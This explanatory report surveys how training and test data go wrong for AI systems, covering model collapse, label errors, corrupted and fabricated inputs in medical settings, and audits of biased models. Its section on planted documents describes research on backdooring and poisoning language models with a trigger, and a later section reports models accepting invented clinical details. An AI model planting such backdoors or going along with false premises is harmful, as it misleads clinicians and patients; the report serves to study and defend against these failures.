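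Machine-made text harms the models trained on it by repeating what is most common and leaving out the rest. If radiologists mention a slight trace of fluid in 40% of their reports on X-rays that show one, a model that always writes the most probable sentence will never mention it. A second model trained on the first model's reports then has no examples of such a mention to learn from.

### Planted documents

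Enlarging the training set may not protect a language model from planted text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

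The researchers also found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model. One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides no evidence against the planted behaviour. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

However, gibberish is easy to notice, and ordinary text contains nothing that would train a model not to produce it after an obscure trigger. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model overlook pneumothoraces in general, because thousands of accurate reports would contradict those documents.

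Later training on clean data can weaken a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly eroded a backdoor that switched the model's language, though they could not predict how fast. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues measured a planted preference for one company over its rival in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). At the highest dose of poisoned data, their 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured that company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Further training on clean conversations cut the gap to 2.6 points. In a 65-million-parameter model, the gap fell less, from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

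Filtering removes most of the web's comment text before training begins. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of the pages whose ordinary reader comments survived text extraction also passed the filters of an openly published data pipeline. But such filters check language and quality, so a well-written false comment can still pass.

### False facts and the decisions that use them

Training on false statements can change a model without a trigger. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements that gave certain countries the wrong capital, and trained matching copies on the same number of true statements. The models trained on false statements assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

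The researchers then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the answers. Training on false data raised the rate of picking the planted capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, but lowered overall accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Many of the extra mistakes were therefore cities that nobody had planted, and an auditor looking for the planted falsehood would not connect these mistakes with it.

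A model could also answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. When trained on half as many false statements, the smallest model still ranked some true capitals above the planted false ones. But those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

Correcting the facts did not always correct the decisions. In one test, Tian and Rizoiu took a model whose training data had false statements in place of the true ones and trained it further on the correct capitals. It then ranked the true capital first in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, yet the game picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. A clean model with identical extra training reached 88.4%. When the false statements had been added beside true ones, which is closer to what happens in a real archive, game accuracy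 after correction was much higher, at 82.7%. Both results come from a single model with three runs each.

General exams are a poor check for such falsehoods. In another experiment, a model trained on a planted false claim about the spleen scored 8.0 points lower than before on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A copy trained on true statements fell almost as far, and the difference between the two was only 0.2 points. The additional training itself had caused nearly all of the loss.

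Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson in New South Wales, but police had taken action against 183 people for various offences and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers included the number 183, so a search for it would have missed the other eight.

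### Archives that fill with machine-written reports

In the closed loop run by He and colleagues, false reassurance rose from 13.3% to 40.3% over four generations without any attacker. Each generation began as a fresh copy of the original model, so only the worsening training text can explain the increase.

They ran similar loops on text alone. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 216,307 X-ray reports, the average impression shrank only from 39 to 34 words, but the standard deviation of its length fell from 33.6 to 7.2. Long reports on complicated patients had largely disappeared. In a sample of fourth-generation reports, they found no mention of a mass, a nodule or a fracture. In discharge instructions, advice such as how to take medicines and when to return to hospital fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words.

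A larger model, Qwen3-8B, deteriorated in a way that simple checks would miss. After training on notes from an eye clinic, the number of distinct words it used rose from 11,195 to 37,456, an apparent gain in variety. Much of the added vocabulary was irrelevant, and terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer.

He and colleagues also measured how much work it takes to make such text usable. Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, covering the same 25 patients in each of four generations, until they considered each one acceptable. They rewrote 56.8% of the content in the first generation, 65.4% in the second and an average of 87.6% in the third and fourth. The first-generation model had learned from real summaries, so the 56.8% reflects its ordinary weakness rather than contamination. By the third and fourth generations, contamination had added roughly 31 percentage points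 to the share that physicians rewrote.

In this arrangement, the damage meant extra work for the physicians. That is better than harm to patients, but it depended on the physicians being assigned to find and fix faults. The study measured the extent of their changes, but not how many errors remained afterward.

Synthetic images were also poor substitutes for real ones. The researchers trained one set of X-ray classifiers on 5,000 real images and another on 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested both on 500 real images. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Training on synthetic images lowered AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 each for fractures and fluid around the lung. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement.

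### How much real data prevents collapse

Researchers call this decline over successive generations model collapse. The worst case is training on machine-made data alone, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable in that case. The effect is weaker when machine-made data is added to the real data instead of replacing it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose machine-written reports preserve only a share $k$ of the mentions of some rare finding in their training data, and that a share $f$ of each generation's training data consists of original human reports. If $x_t$ is how often generation $t$'s training data mention the finding, relative to the original archive, then

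$$x_{t+1}=f+(1-f)\,k\,x_t$$

With $k=0.5$ and no real data, 6% of the mentions are left after four rounds, and the decline continues towards zero. When some of the data is real, the mentions level off at 40% of the original level with 25% real data, 67% with 50%, and 86% with 75%.

He and colleagues tried the same proportions with GPT-2 and X-ray reports. They measured perplexity on real reports. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, and it was about 5.4 for the model trained only on real reports.

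| Real data in each generation | Perplexity after four generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.19 |
| 50% | 6.81 |
| 75% | 6.21 |

The first figure has a standard deviation of 209.0, so its exact value means little, but the gap between it and the others is very large. Adding more machine-made text did not help, as perplexity rose to 346.6 when the researchers expanded the synthetic set from 5,000 reports to 25,000.

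He and colleagues also tested a filter that kept the machine-written reports closest to real ones and favoured unusual real reports. With 25% real data, the filter raised the vocabulary from 43 distinct words to 93, though models trained only on real reports used thousands. Perplexity fell only from 8.19 to 8.09. The filter did more for synthetic X-ray images, improving their quality score by 40% and nearly matching an unfiltered mixture with twice as much real data. None of these tests measured false reassurance, so they don't show whether a mixed archive would have kept the report-writing model from declaring a diseased lung normal.

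Other papers differ widely on how much machine-made data is safe. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), performance held up when such data supplied 10% to 20% of the training mixture for one to three rounds. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving. Both findings can be true, because a model may keep its current accuracy even when more data no longer improves it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise shows that accumulating data can prevent collapse without improving the model from round to round.

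Developers can also change the training procedure. The method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores words that the model predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to be machine-generated. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse.

In a working hospital, unlike in all these loops, radiologists edit the drafts before signing them, as they did in the hospitals that Huang and colleagues studied. Many archived reports are therefore written partly by a person and partly by a machine. If the radiologist restores what the draft left out, $k$ is close to 1 and little is lost, but if the radiologist signs without reading, the hospital gets a slower version of the closed loop.

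### Wrong answers in test sets

Wrong labels in the test records distort a model's score. Let $a$ again be a model's true accuracy on a yes-or-no task and $e$ the share of test labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model's score is

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)\,e$$

The second term counts cases where the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. A model that is truly 95% accurate scores 90.5% when 5% of the labels are wrong.

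Errors of this kind lower scores but don't change which of two models comes out ahead, because the score still rises with $a$. Several audits fit this pattern. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key it doubted. Removing the 125 questions that remained in doubt raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and changed their order only by breaking a tie between two of them. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the doubtful questions. According to *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets. Rankings on two of them changed only when the auditors gave the mislabelled items more weight.

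A few wrong labels can distort the result much more when a disease is rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a test of 10,000 patients labeled by a language model from their radiology reports. If 1,000 patients have the disease and the language model wrongly labels 10% of the other 9,000 as diseased, the labels show 1,900 cases. A perfect diagnostic model finds only the 1,000 real cases, so it appears to find just 53%. (The abstract attributes the 53% to a 5% error rate, but that rate would give 69%.) A hospital that believed the result might tell its radiologists to distrust a perfect model.

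The formula also fails when the model has learned the same mistakes that appear in the test. If the 95% accurate model's errors exactly match the wrong labels, it scores 100% while a perfect model scores 95%, so the test ranks the worse model first.

Something similar has happened with RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of scanned documents. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet a model has scored 98.8% accuracy. Even if the model disagreed only with wrong labels, it would still have reproduced almost nine-tenths of them. One possible reason is that about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a similar risk in medical collections, where models can learn a dataset's annotation errors instead of the disease.

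The original labels in ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, favoured models trained on data with the same labelling habits. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. The new labels raised the scores of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 points, but raised those of multimodal language models, which learn from much broader data, by 5 to 6 points. Part of the gain came from the new scoring, which accepts any of several objects in an image.

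Test sets made up of "hard" cases are especially prone to wrong labels. Developers often build them from items that existing models get wrong, but a correct answer is also marked wrong when the label is false. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them missed. Of those with a settled new label, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind of item developers want in a hard test. A team that uses such a set to learn where people should take over from a model could end up studying labelling errors instead.

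Some errors come from the software that produces the answers. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate clinical risk scores from a patient's notes. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists more than 20 errors in its official calculators, including wrong coefficients and typing errors that silently set part of a score to zero. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes one answer for which GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and another that counted one item of a coma scale twice. A third question asked for a correction that did not apply to the patient, so a model that rightly declined to answer would be marked wrong.

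### Finding and removing bad records

Most cleaning tools look for records whose label disagrees with a model's prediction. According to *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), they can leave many errors behind, particularly when bad labels have already damaged the model that does the checking. They can also delete good records. In the ImageNet counts, deleting every image that all 66 classifiers missed would remove only about a fifth of the wrong labels, and 39% of the deleted images would be correctly labeled. In medicine, those correct but difficult records may be the unusual cases that a model most needs.

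Watching a model during training gives more information. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* tracks how the model's uncertainty about each image changes over time and how often its prediction matches the label, because uncertainty alone cannot distinguish a mislabeled image from a hard one. *LiLAW* keeps all the records but adjusts how much each one counts. On retinal scans with 50% label noise, this recovered about 7 of the 15 points of accuracy lost to the noise.

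Language models can check labels against written reports. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), GPT-5.4 read 24,434 chest CT reports and agreed with 96.4% of the 439,812 existing labels, leaving roughly 16,000 disagreements for radiologists to judge. On a separate sample of 100 reports, a majority vote of several language models matched the radiologists best. Because the check only compares labels with reports, it can't catch a finding that the reporting radiologist missed.

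People alone are not a reliable standard either. Volkov and colleagues began with trained annotators and written guidelines, and found that neither was enough. When GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on difficult images, they accepted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and judged it wrong in the other half. The team therefore had people revisit their labels with a model's suggestions in view, although the suggestions may sway them.

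Another remedy is provenance, a lasting record of where each item came from. He and colleagues recommend that hospitals permanently tag machine-written text, require a minimum share of human-written records in retraining, and have a clinician vouch for any document that goes to a patient. They tested the value of real data but not a tagging system, and *From Collapse to Improvement* notes that nobody has thoroughly evaluated filtering synthetic data. Tags would let developers control the proportion of machine-written reports in an archive, but would not reveal a pneumothorax that a radiologist missed in a report written without machine help.

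## Experiments on models given noisy, wrong or unfamiliar inputs

A model trained on good data can still fail when its input is noisy, wrong or unfamiliar. Researchers study this by keeping the model fixed and changing only its inputs.

What counts as a failure depends on whether the input is noisy, wrong or unfamiliar. For example, a program might read patients' messages and advise them whether to see a doctor. A noisy message, full of typing errors, has a clean version, so the test is whether the advice stays the same for both. A wrong input might be a neatly written message that names the wrong drug. Its spelling doesn't reveal the mistake, and the best response may be to question what the patient wrote. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input might be a correct message about an illness that first appeared after training. There is no cleaner version to compare it with, and the best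 response may be to pass it to a person.

### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier's confidence depends mainly on how far an input lies from the decision boundary, so it can be high even when the input is far from every training example. This makes confidence an unreliable way to decide which inputs to pass on, although it is the obvious one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model separates harmless spots on a lung X-ray from suspicious ones by diameter alone. Its training examples measured between 4 and 16 mm, and it learned to give a spot of diameter $d$ this probability of being suspicious:

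$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(d-10)}}$$

At 12 mm the model is 73% confident, and at 16 mm it is 95% confident. Suppose a patient forgets to take off a shirt with a 40 mm metal button. The model classifies the button as suspicious with more than 99.9999% confidence, because its formula doesn't account for how many training examples were near 40 mm. Large neural networks are far more complicated, but many consist of joined linear pieces. The outermost pieces continue in a straight line beyond the training data, so the networks' scores can grow in the same way.

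A classifier must also divide 100% probability among the classes it was trained on. If those classes are only red, green and blue, it will give at least one of them a probability of one third or more when shown a yellow block. Ordinary training doesn't correct any of this, because it only penalises errors on the training examples.

### Corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern for tests of degraded images in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ordinary photographs at increasing levels of severity. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in ways that arise in real use. For example, one tests models on tissue slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Both came before today's vision-language models, which take an image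 and a question and give an answer in words.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these newer models on 133 combinations of corruption and severity. The nine models in its main comparison answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly on clean images from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. Depending on the model, between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the mild corruptions lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

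A few of the changes did serious damage, and a person looking at the images would not have picked them out. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a faint "glass blur", which jumbles neighbouring pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at their highest severity. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from changing the image's resolution or warping its shape. Someone who looked at the images to decide when to trust the model would probably doubt it on the dark ones, where it was nearly as good as usual, and trust it on the slightly blurred ones. If the software resizes each image before the model receives it, the person may never see the version that causes the problem.

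Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions with no image, which gives a baseline for judging these losses. One model, Molmo2-8B, scored 88.4% with clean images and 40.0% without any. The most damaging corruption lowered its score by 33.9 points, or about 70% of the 48.4 points that clean images had added.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. The largest Qwen model tested has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest, but both lost more than a tenth of their score on clean inputs when given 3.8% of the corruptions. All the models were fairly small and openly available, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

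Corruption does damage partly by making images harder for a model to tell apart. A model represents each image internally as a long list of numbers, and *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites research by Bao and colleagues in which corruption made these lists more similar, even for images of different things. Vision models also tend to rely on texture, and blur removes fine texture. The same paper cites a finding that accuracy and robustness are only weakly correlated, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

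### Mistyped and emotional messages

According to *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), language models handle slang and typing errors better than earlier language software did because they have learned how everyday words correspond to medical terms. A change in spelling can still alter their advice.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used about 200 patient messages, some written by GPT-4 about cancer patients and the rest taken from a medical forum on Reddit. The study altered each message in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. Simple rules added typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks or capitals, while a language model changed the tone or the patient's gender. Four models answered every version three times, and another model recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to come in, or to have a test or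 referral.

Models often give different answers to the same message. The researchers therefore measured how often the advice changed when they sent the same message again, and subtracted that rate from the rate for altered messages. The figures below are for advice to manage at home, in percentage points above this background rate.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
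|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Anxious wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though more patients who needed care were told to stay at home, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. After extra spaces were added, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

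In a separate test, models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, in some versions by questioning a simulated patient. Typing errors lowered their accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points and extra spaces by 6.7 to 9.1 points, depending on the conversation format.

The results for tone are harder to interpret than those for typing errors, because a patient who describes pain more vividly may seem sicker, and a doctor might reasonably change the advice too. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, therefore collected 7,356 answers from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians matched it 90.5% of the time. Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy to begin with, but its accuracy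 never fell by more than 3.6 points.

The researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the rewording. Averaged over four changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' figure is weak evidence because the researchers selected the cases for the physicians' consistency. The models' losses are better evidence because they occurred on cases where the rewording hadn't changed the physicians' majority view.

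The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, the altered messages led models to recommend too little care. In the 2026 study, most of the models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. It therefore seems well established that the advice is unstable, but whether it shifts towards too much or too little care probably depends on the model and the question.

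Neither study included a leading model of 2026, and the second did not repeat the test with typing errors. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) is the closest test of newer models. GPT-5 extracted medical information well from long, repetitive accounts but did worse when the patient's account was emotional. DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did better on emotional accounts than on long, repetitive ones. A team that switches models therefore can't assume that the new one has the same weaknesses.

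### Invented details in clean notes

Wrong inputs cause larger failures. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of six models on 300 case notes written by physicians. Each note contained one invented detail, such as a disease, laboratory test or clinical sign that doesn't exist. Each model answered every note under three settings, giving 5,400 answers. An answer counted as a failure if the model accepted the invented detail or elaborated on it.

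With ordinary settings, the models failed 66% of the time on average. An instruction warning the models about possible false information cut the average to 44%. The failure rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Removing the randomness from the models' answers did not significantly improve the results.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure rate of 65% for GPT-5, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A single warning instruction cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, so most of its failures can't have come from an inability to recognise the invented terms. More likely, models accept a question's premise by default, which is usually sensible because most terms in most notes are real. A warning might also make a model doubt real but rare diseases, which these failure rates don't measure.

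The closest repeat in 2026 is an orthodontics study, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026). It put 100 questions to five models in May and June, and 45 of the questions contained something invented, such as a brand of braces. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some doubt in 42.2% of its answers to those 45 questions, and Llama 3.3 did so in 8.9%. Across all five models, 26.7% of the answers to these questions contained an error that could alter treatment, compared with 1.8% of answers to the other questions. The scoring rules exaggerate this gap because a fabricated treatment protocol counted as an error only when the question itself contained an invention.

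Hiding the invention inside an otherwise realistic question made little difference. The rate of treatment-altering errors was 24.8% for those questions and 29.0% for questions that asked directly about something invented. The same questions tended to mislead all five models, so a second model would often have been a poor check on the first.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classed the test by Omar, Sorin and colleagues as unlike real use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. That is a fair objection to reading 66% as a rate for hospital wards. But accidental errors also get into medical records, and some are harder to catch than invented details. Software could flag any disease that isn't in a medical dictionary, but it wouldn't flag a real disease entered in the wrong patient's notes.

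A larger study, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, included real discharge letters to which doctors had added false statements. According to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, researchers put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models and found that false claims in professional clinical language were especially likely to mislead the models. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concluded in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a claim's wording affects these models more than whether it is correct. If clinicians also trust a formal letter more than a casual remark, they will tend to accept the same false statements as the models.

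Leaving out information can do as much damage as adding something false. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability* reports that accuracy fell most when researchers removed examination findings or the results of laboratory and diagnostic tests. Commercial models remained more accurate than the others but lost more accuracy when those details were missing. A model's answer may also not show that information was missing. Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of cases when a researcher left out the images that went with medical questions. Outside experiments, people who consult a chatbot also often leave out facts.

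### A sorting robot with the lights off

In all these tests the model itself stayed fixed. A model that goes on learning at work can also adapt to a bad input, and that creates a problem of its own. Rimawi and Todescato (2024), in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, describe a robot arm that learns from a person how to sort red, green and blue objects into three boxes. It starts with no knowledge of which colour goes where. For each object on the conveyor belt:

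1. A camera above the belt photographs the object, and software turns the image into a colour histogram, a count of how much of each colour it contains.
2. The model assigns a probability to each of the three boxes.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.40, the robot sorts the object itself. The person can still step in if it chooses the wrong box.
4. If the highest probability is below 0.40, the person sorts the object. A second camera tracks the person's movements, and the model learns from the example.

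The researchers chose the threshold of 0.40 by trial. A threshold of 0.33 was too low because the highest of three probabilities is always at least one third, so the robot would almost never ask for help. At 0.50, the robot needed longer training before it could work steadily.

Performance was the share of the last five objects that the robot had sorted without help. Once the robot had learned the task, this share stayed at or above two in five for 34 objects. The experimenters then switched off the camera's lights. The same objects now produced different colour histograms, and the robot's share dropped to zero. The person took over, the model learned from the dark images, and the robot gradually began to sort by itself again. The person stepped in for 44 of the 82 objects in this phase (54%).

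The robot recovered only modestly. The researchers counted its performance as acceptable once it returned to the lowest level it had reached in the steady period. The robot could meet that standard while the person was still sorting three of every five objects.

When the researchers switched the lights back on, the robot's performance collapsed a second time, although it had first learned in these same conditions. *CAIS-DMA* (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model's training data now included everything it had learned in the dark. Each correction during that phase had adjusted the model to fit dark images, so it no longer fitted normal images well. The person had to teach it again before it returned to steady work. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) reports later experiments with a robot of this kind, in which repeated disruptions caused catastrophic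 forgetting, where new learning overwrites old. The second drop in the lights experiment could have come from such overwriting or from old knowledge that remained but was mixed with misleading new examples, and a single run can't establish which.

One remedy is to stop the model from learning while the fault lasts. This makes a second drop less likely, but the robot then needs more outside support until someone fixes the lights. The better choice depends on whether the change is permanent. The model should learn from the new images if the factory has switched to dimmer lamps, but probably not if a bulb has failed. The person deciding may not yet know which has happened.

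This case was favourable in one respect, because the model's confidence fell when its input changed, so the robot asked for help. If the darkness had made red objects look convincingly blue, the robot could have kept putting them in the wrong box. The performance measure might not have shown these mistakes, because it counts objects sorted without help, so a mistake the person overlooks counts as a success.

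The run used one robot in one laboratory and covered 208 objects in three colours. Rimawi's thesis adds more real-world experiments and hundreds of simulated ones, with darkness and altered contrast as the disturbances. These experiments make the pattern more credible for this kind of robot but provide little evidence about other tasks. A conveyor belt is also an unusually controlled setting. Tan and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot in a park meets a far wider range of inputs than one in an apartment, and that nobody can list all of them in advance.

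### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers can't anticipate every unfamiliar input, so some add a detector that alerts a person to step in. The robot's threshold is a simple detector that treats low confidence as a sign of trouble. It fails whenever the model is wrong with high confidence, as with the metal button.

Other detectors measure how far the input is from the training examples, without using the model's answer. They might compare the model's internal list of numbers for a new image with the lists for its training images, and flag the image if even the nearest of those lists is too far away. Such a detector could catch the button, because no training example measured close to 40 mm. It is less certain to catch a corruption that moves the lists for different images closer together.

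Every detector needs a cut-off. A strict one misses unfamiliar inputs and a loose one raises false alarms, which add up quickly because most inputs are familiar. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 90% of those while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest. It catches 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. That makes 585 alarms, of which 15% are genuine. The same detector looks very different when unfamiliar inputs are rarer or more common:

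| Unfamiliar inputs among 10,000 | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

If each alarm takes two minutes to check, checking all 585 takes 19.5 hours, of which 16.5 are spent on familiar inputs. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%, and a cut-off strict enough to achieve that would usually miss more unfamiliar inputs.

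The person may also ignore an alarm. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) reports that safety analysts in industries such as chemicals typically assume that operators fail to respond to one alarm in ten. At that rate, the person would act on 81 of the 90 genuine alarms, and 19 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs would get through. People who have learned that 85% of the alarms are false would probably ignore more of them.

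Lasting changes are much easier to detect than single odd inputs, because evidence accumulates over many inputs. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 50 ordinary images produce two or three alarms on average. If the lights fail and the detector flags 90% of dark images, the next 50 produce about 45. A supervisor could wait for ten alarms in 50 images before stopping the line and would rarely stop it unnecessarily, if false alarms are independent of each other. The robot may missort some objects during the short delay before the line stops.

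These detectors offer little protection against wrong inputs. A letter that places a collapsed lung on the wrong side resembles thousands of correct letters, and a fluent case note with one invented disease resembles a correct note. The model can also be right about an unfamiliar input, so some alarms that correctly flag unfamiliar inputs take up the person's time without improving accuracy. When the model would be wrong, passing the case to a person may not help either, because people can also be less accurate on unfamiliar cases.

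## Audits of models that learned incomplete or incorrect knowledge

A model with incomplete knowledge can fail even when its input is clear, familiar and correct. It still scores well on an ordinary test because the held-out records have the same gaps as the training records. Researchers have usually found such flaws through audits, comparing the finished model with evidence its developers never used.

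### A missing variable

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

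In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. But the models received only facts about the patient, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, and nothing about that treatment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatic patients who don't get intensive care, 5% of those who do, and 10% of other patients. If all 1,000 asthmatic patients in the training data got intensive care, then 50 of them died, so the model learns that asthmatic patients have a 5% risk of death. A hospital that admits only patients with a predicted risk above 8% will then send the next 1,000 asthmatic patients home, and 200 of them will die.

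The held-out asthmatic patients had intensive care too, so 5% of them died and the model's prediction looks exactly right. A safer model would look worse. If a model predicts a risk $p$ for patients who die at a rate $q$, its average squared error is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

When $q$ is 5%, predicting 5% gives an error of 0.0475, while predicting 20%, the true risk at home, gives 0.07. A developer who chose by test score would pick the 5% prediction, which sends these patients home.

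Adding treatment to the records would not be enough. Every asthmatic patient in this invented archive received intensive care, so the records cannot show what would happen without it, and withholding care to find out would be unethical. The correction has to come from medical knowledge.

Whether the pattern is a flaw also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, which the model predicts correctly.

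The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The team still judged the networks too risky for real patients. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but couldn't see what other errors of the same kind the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have made the same error about them.

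### A wrong target

Many US health systems use models to help choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used model at a hospital with 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The model used one year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict their medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

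The researchers compared patients' scores with their medical records and found that, at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' need.

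The model predicted cost well. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so even a developer who checked the cost predictions separately by race would have found little wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) similarly argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

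| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

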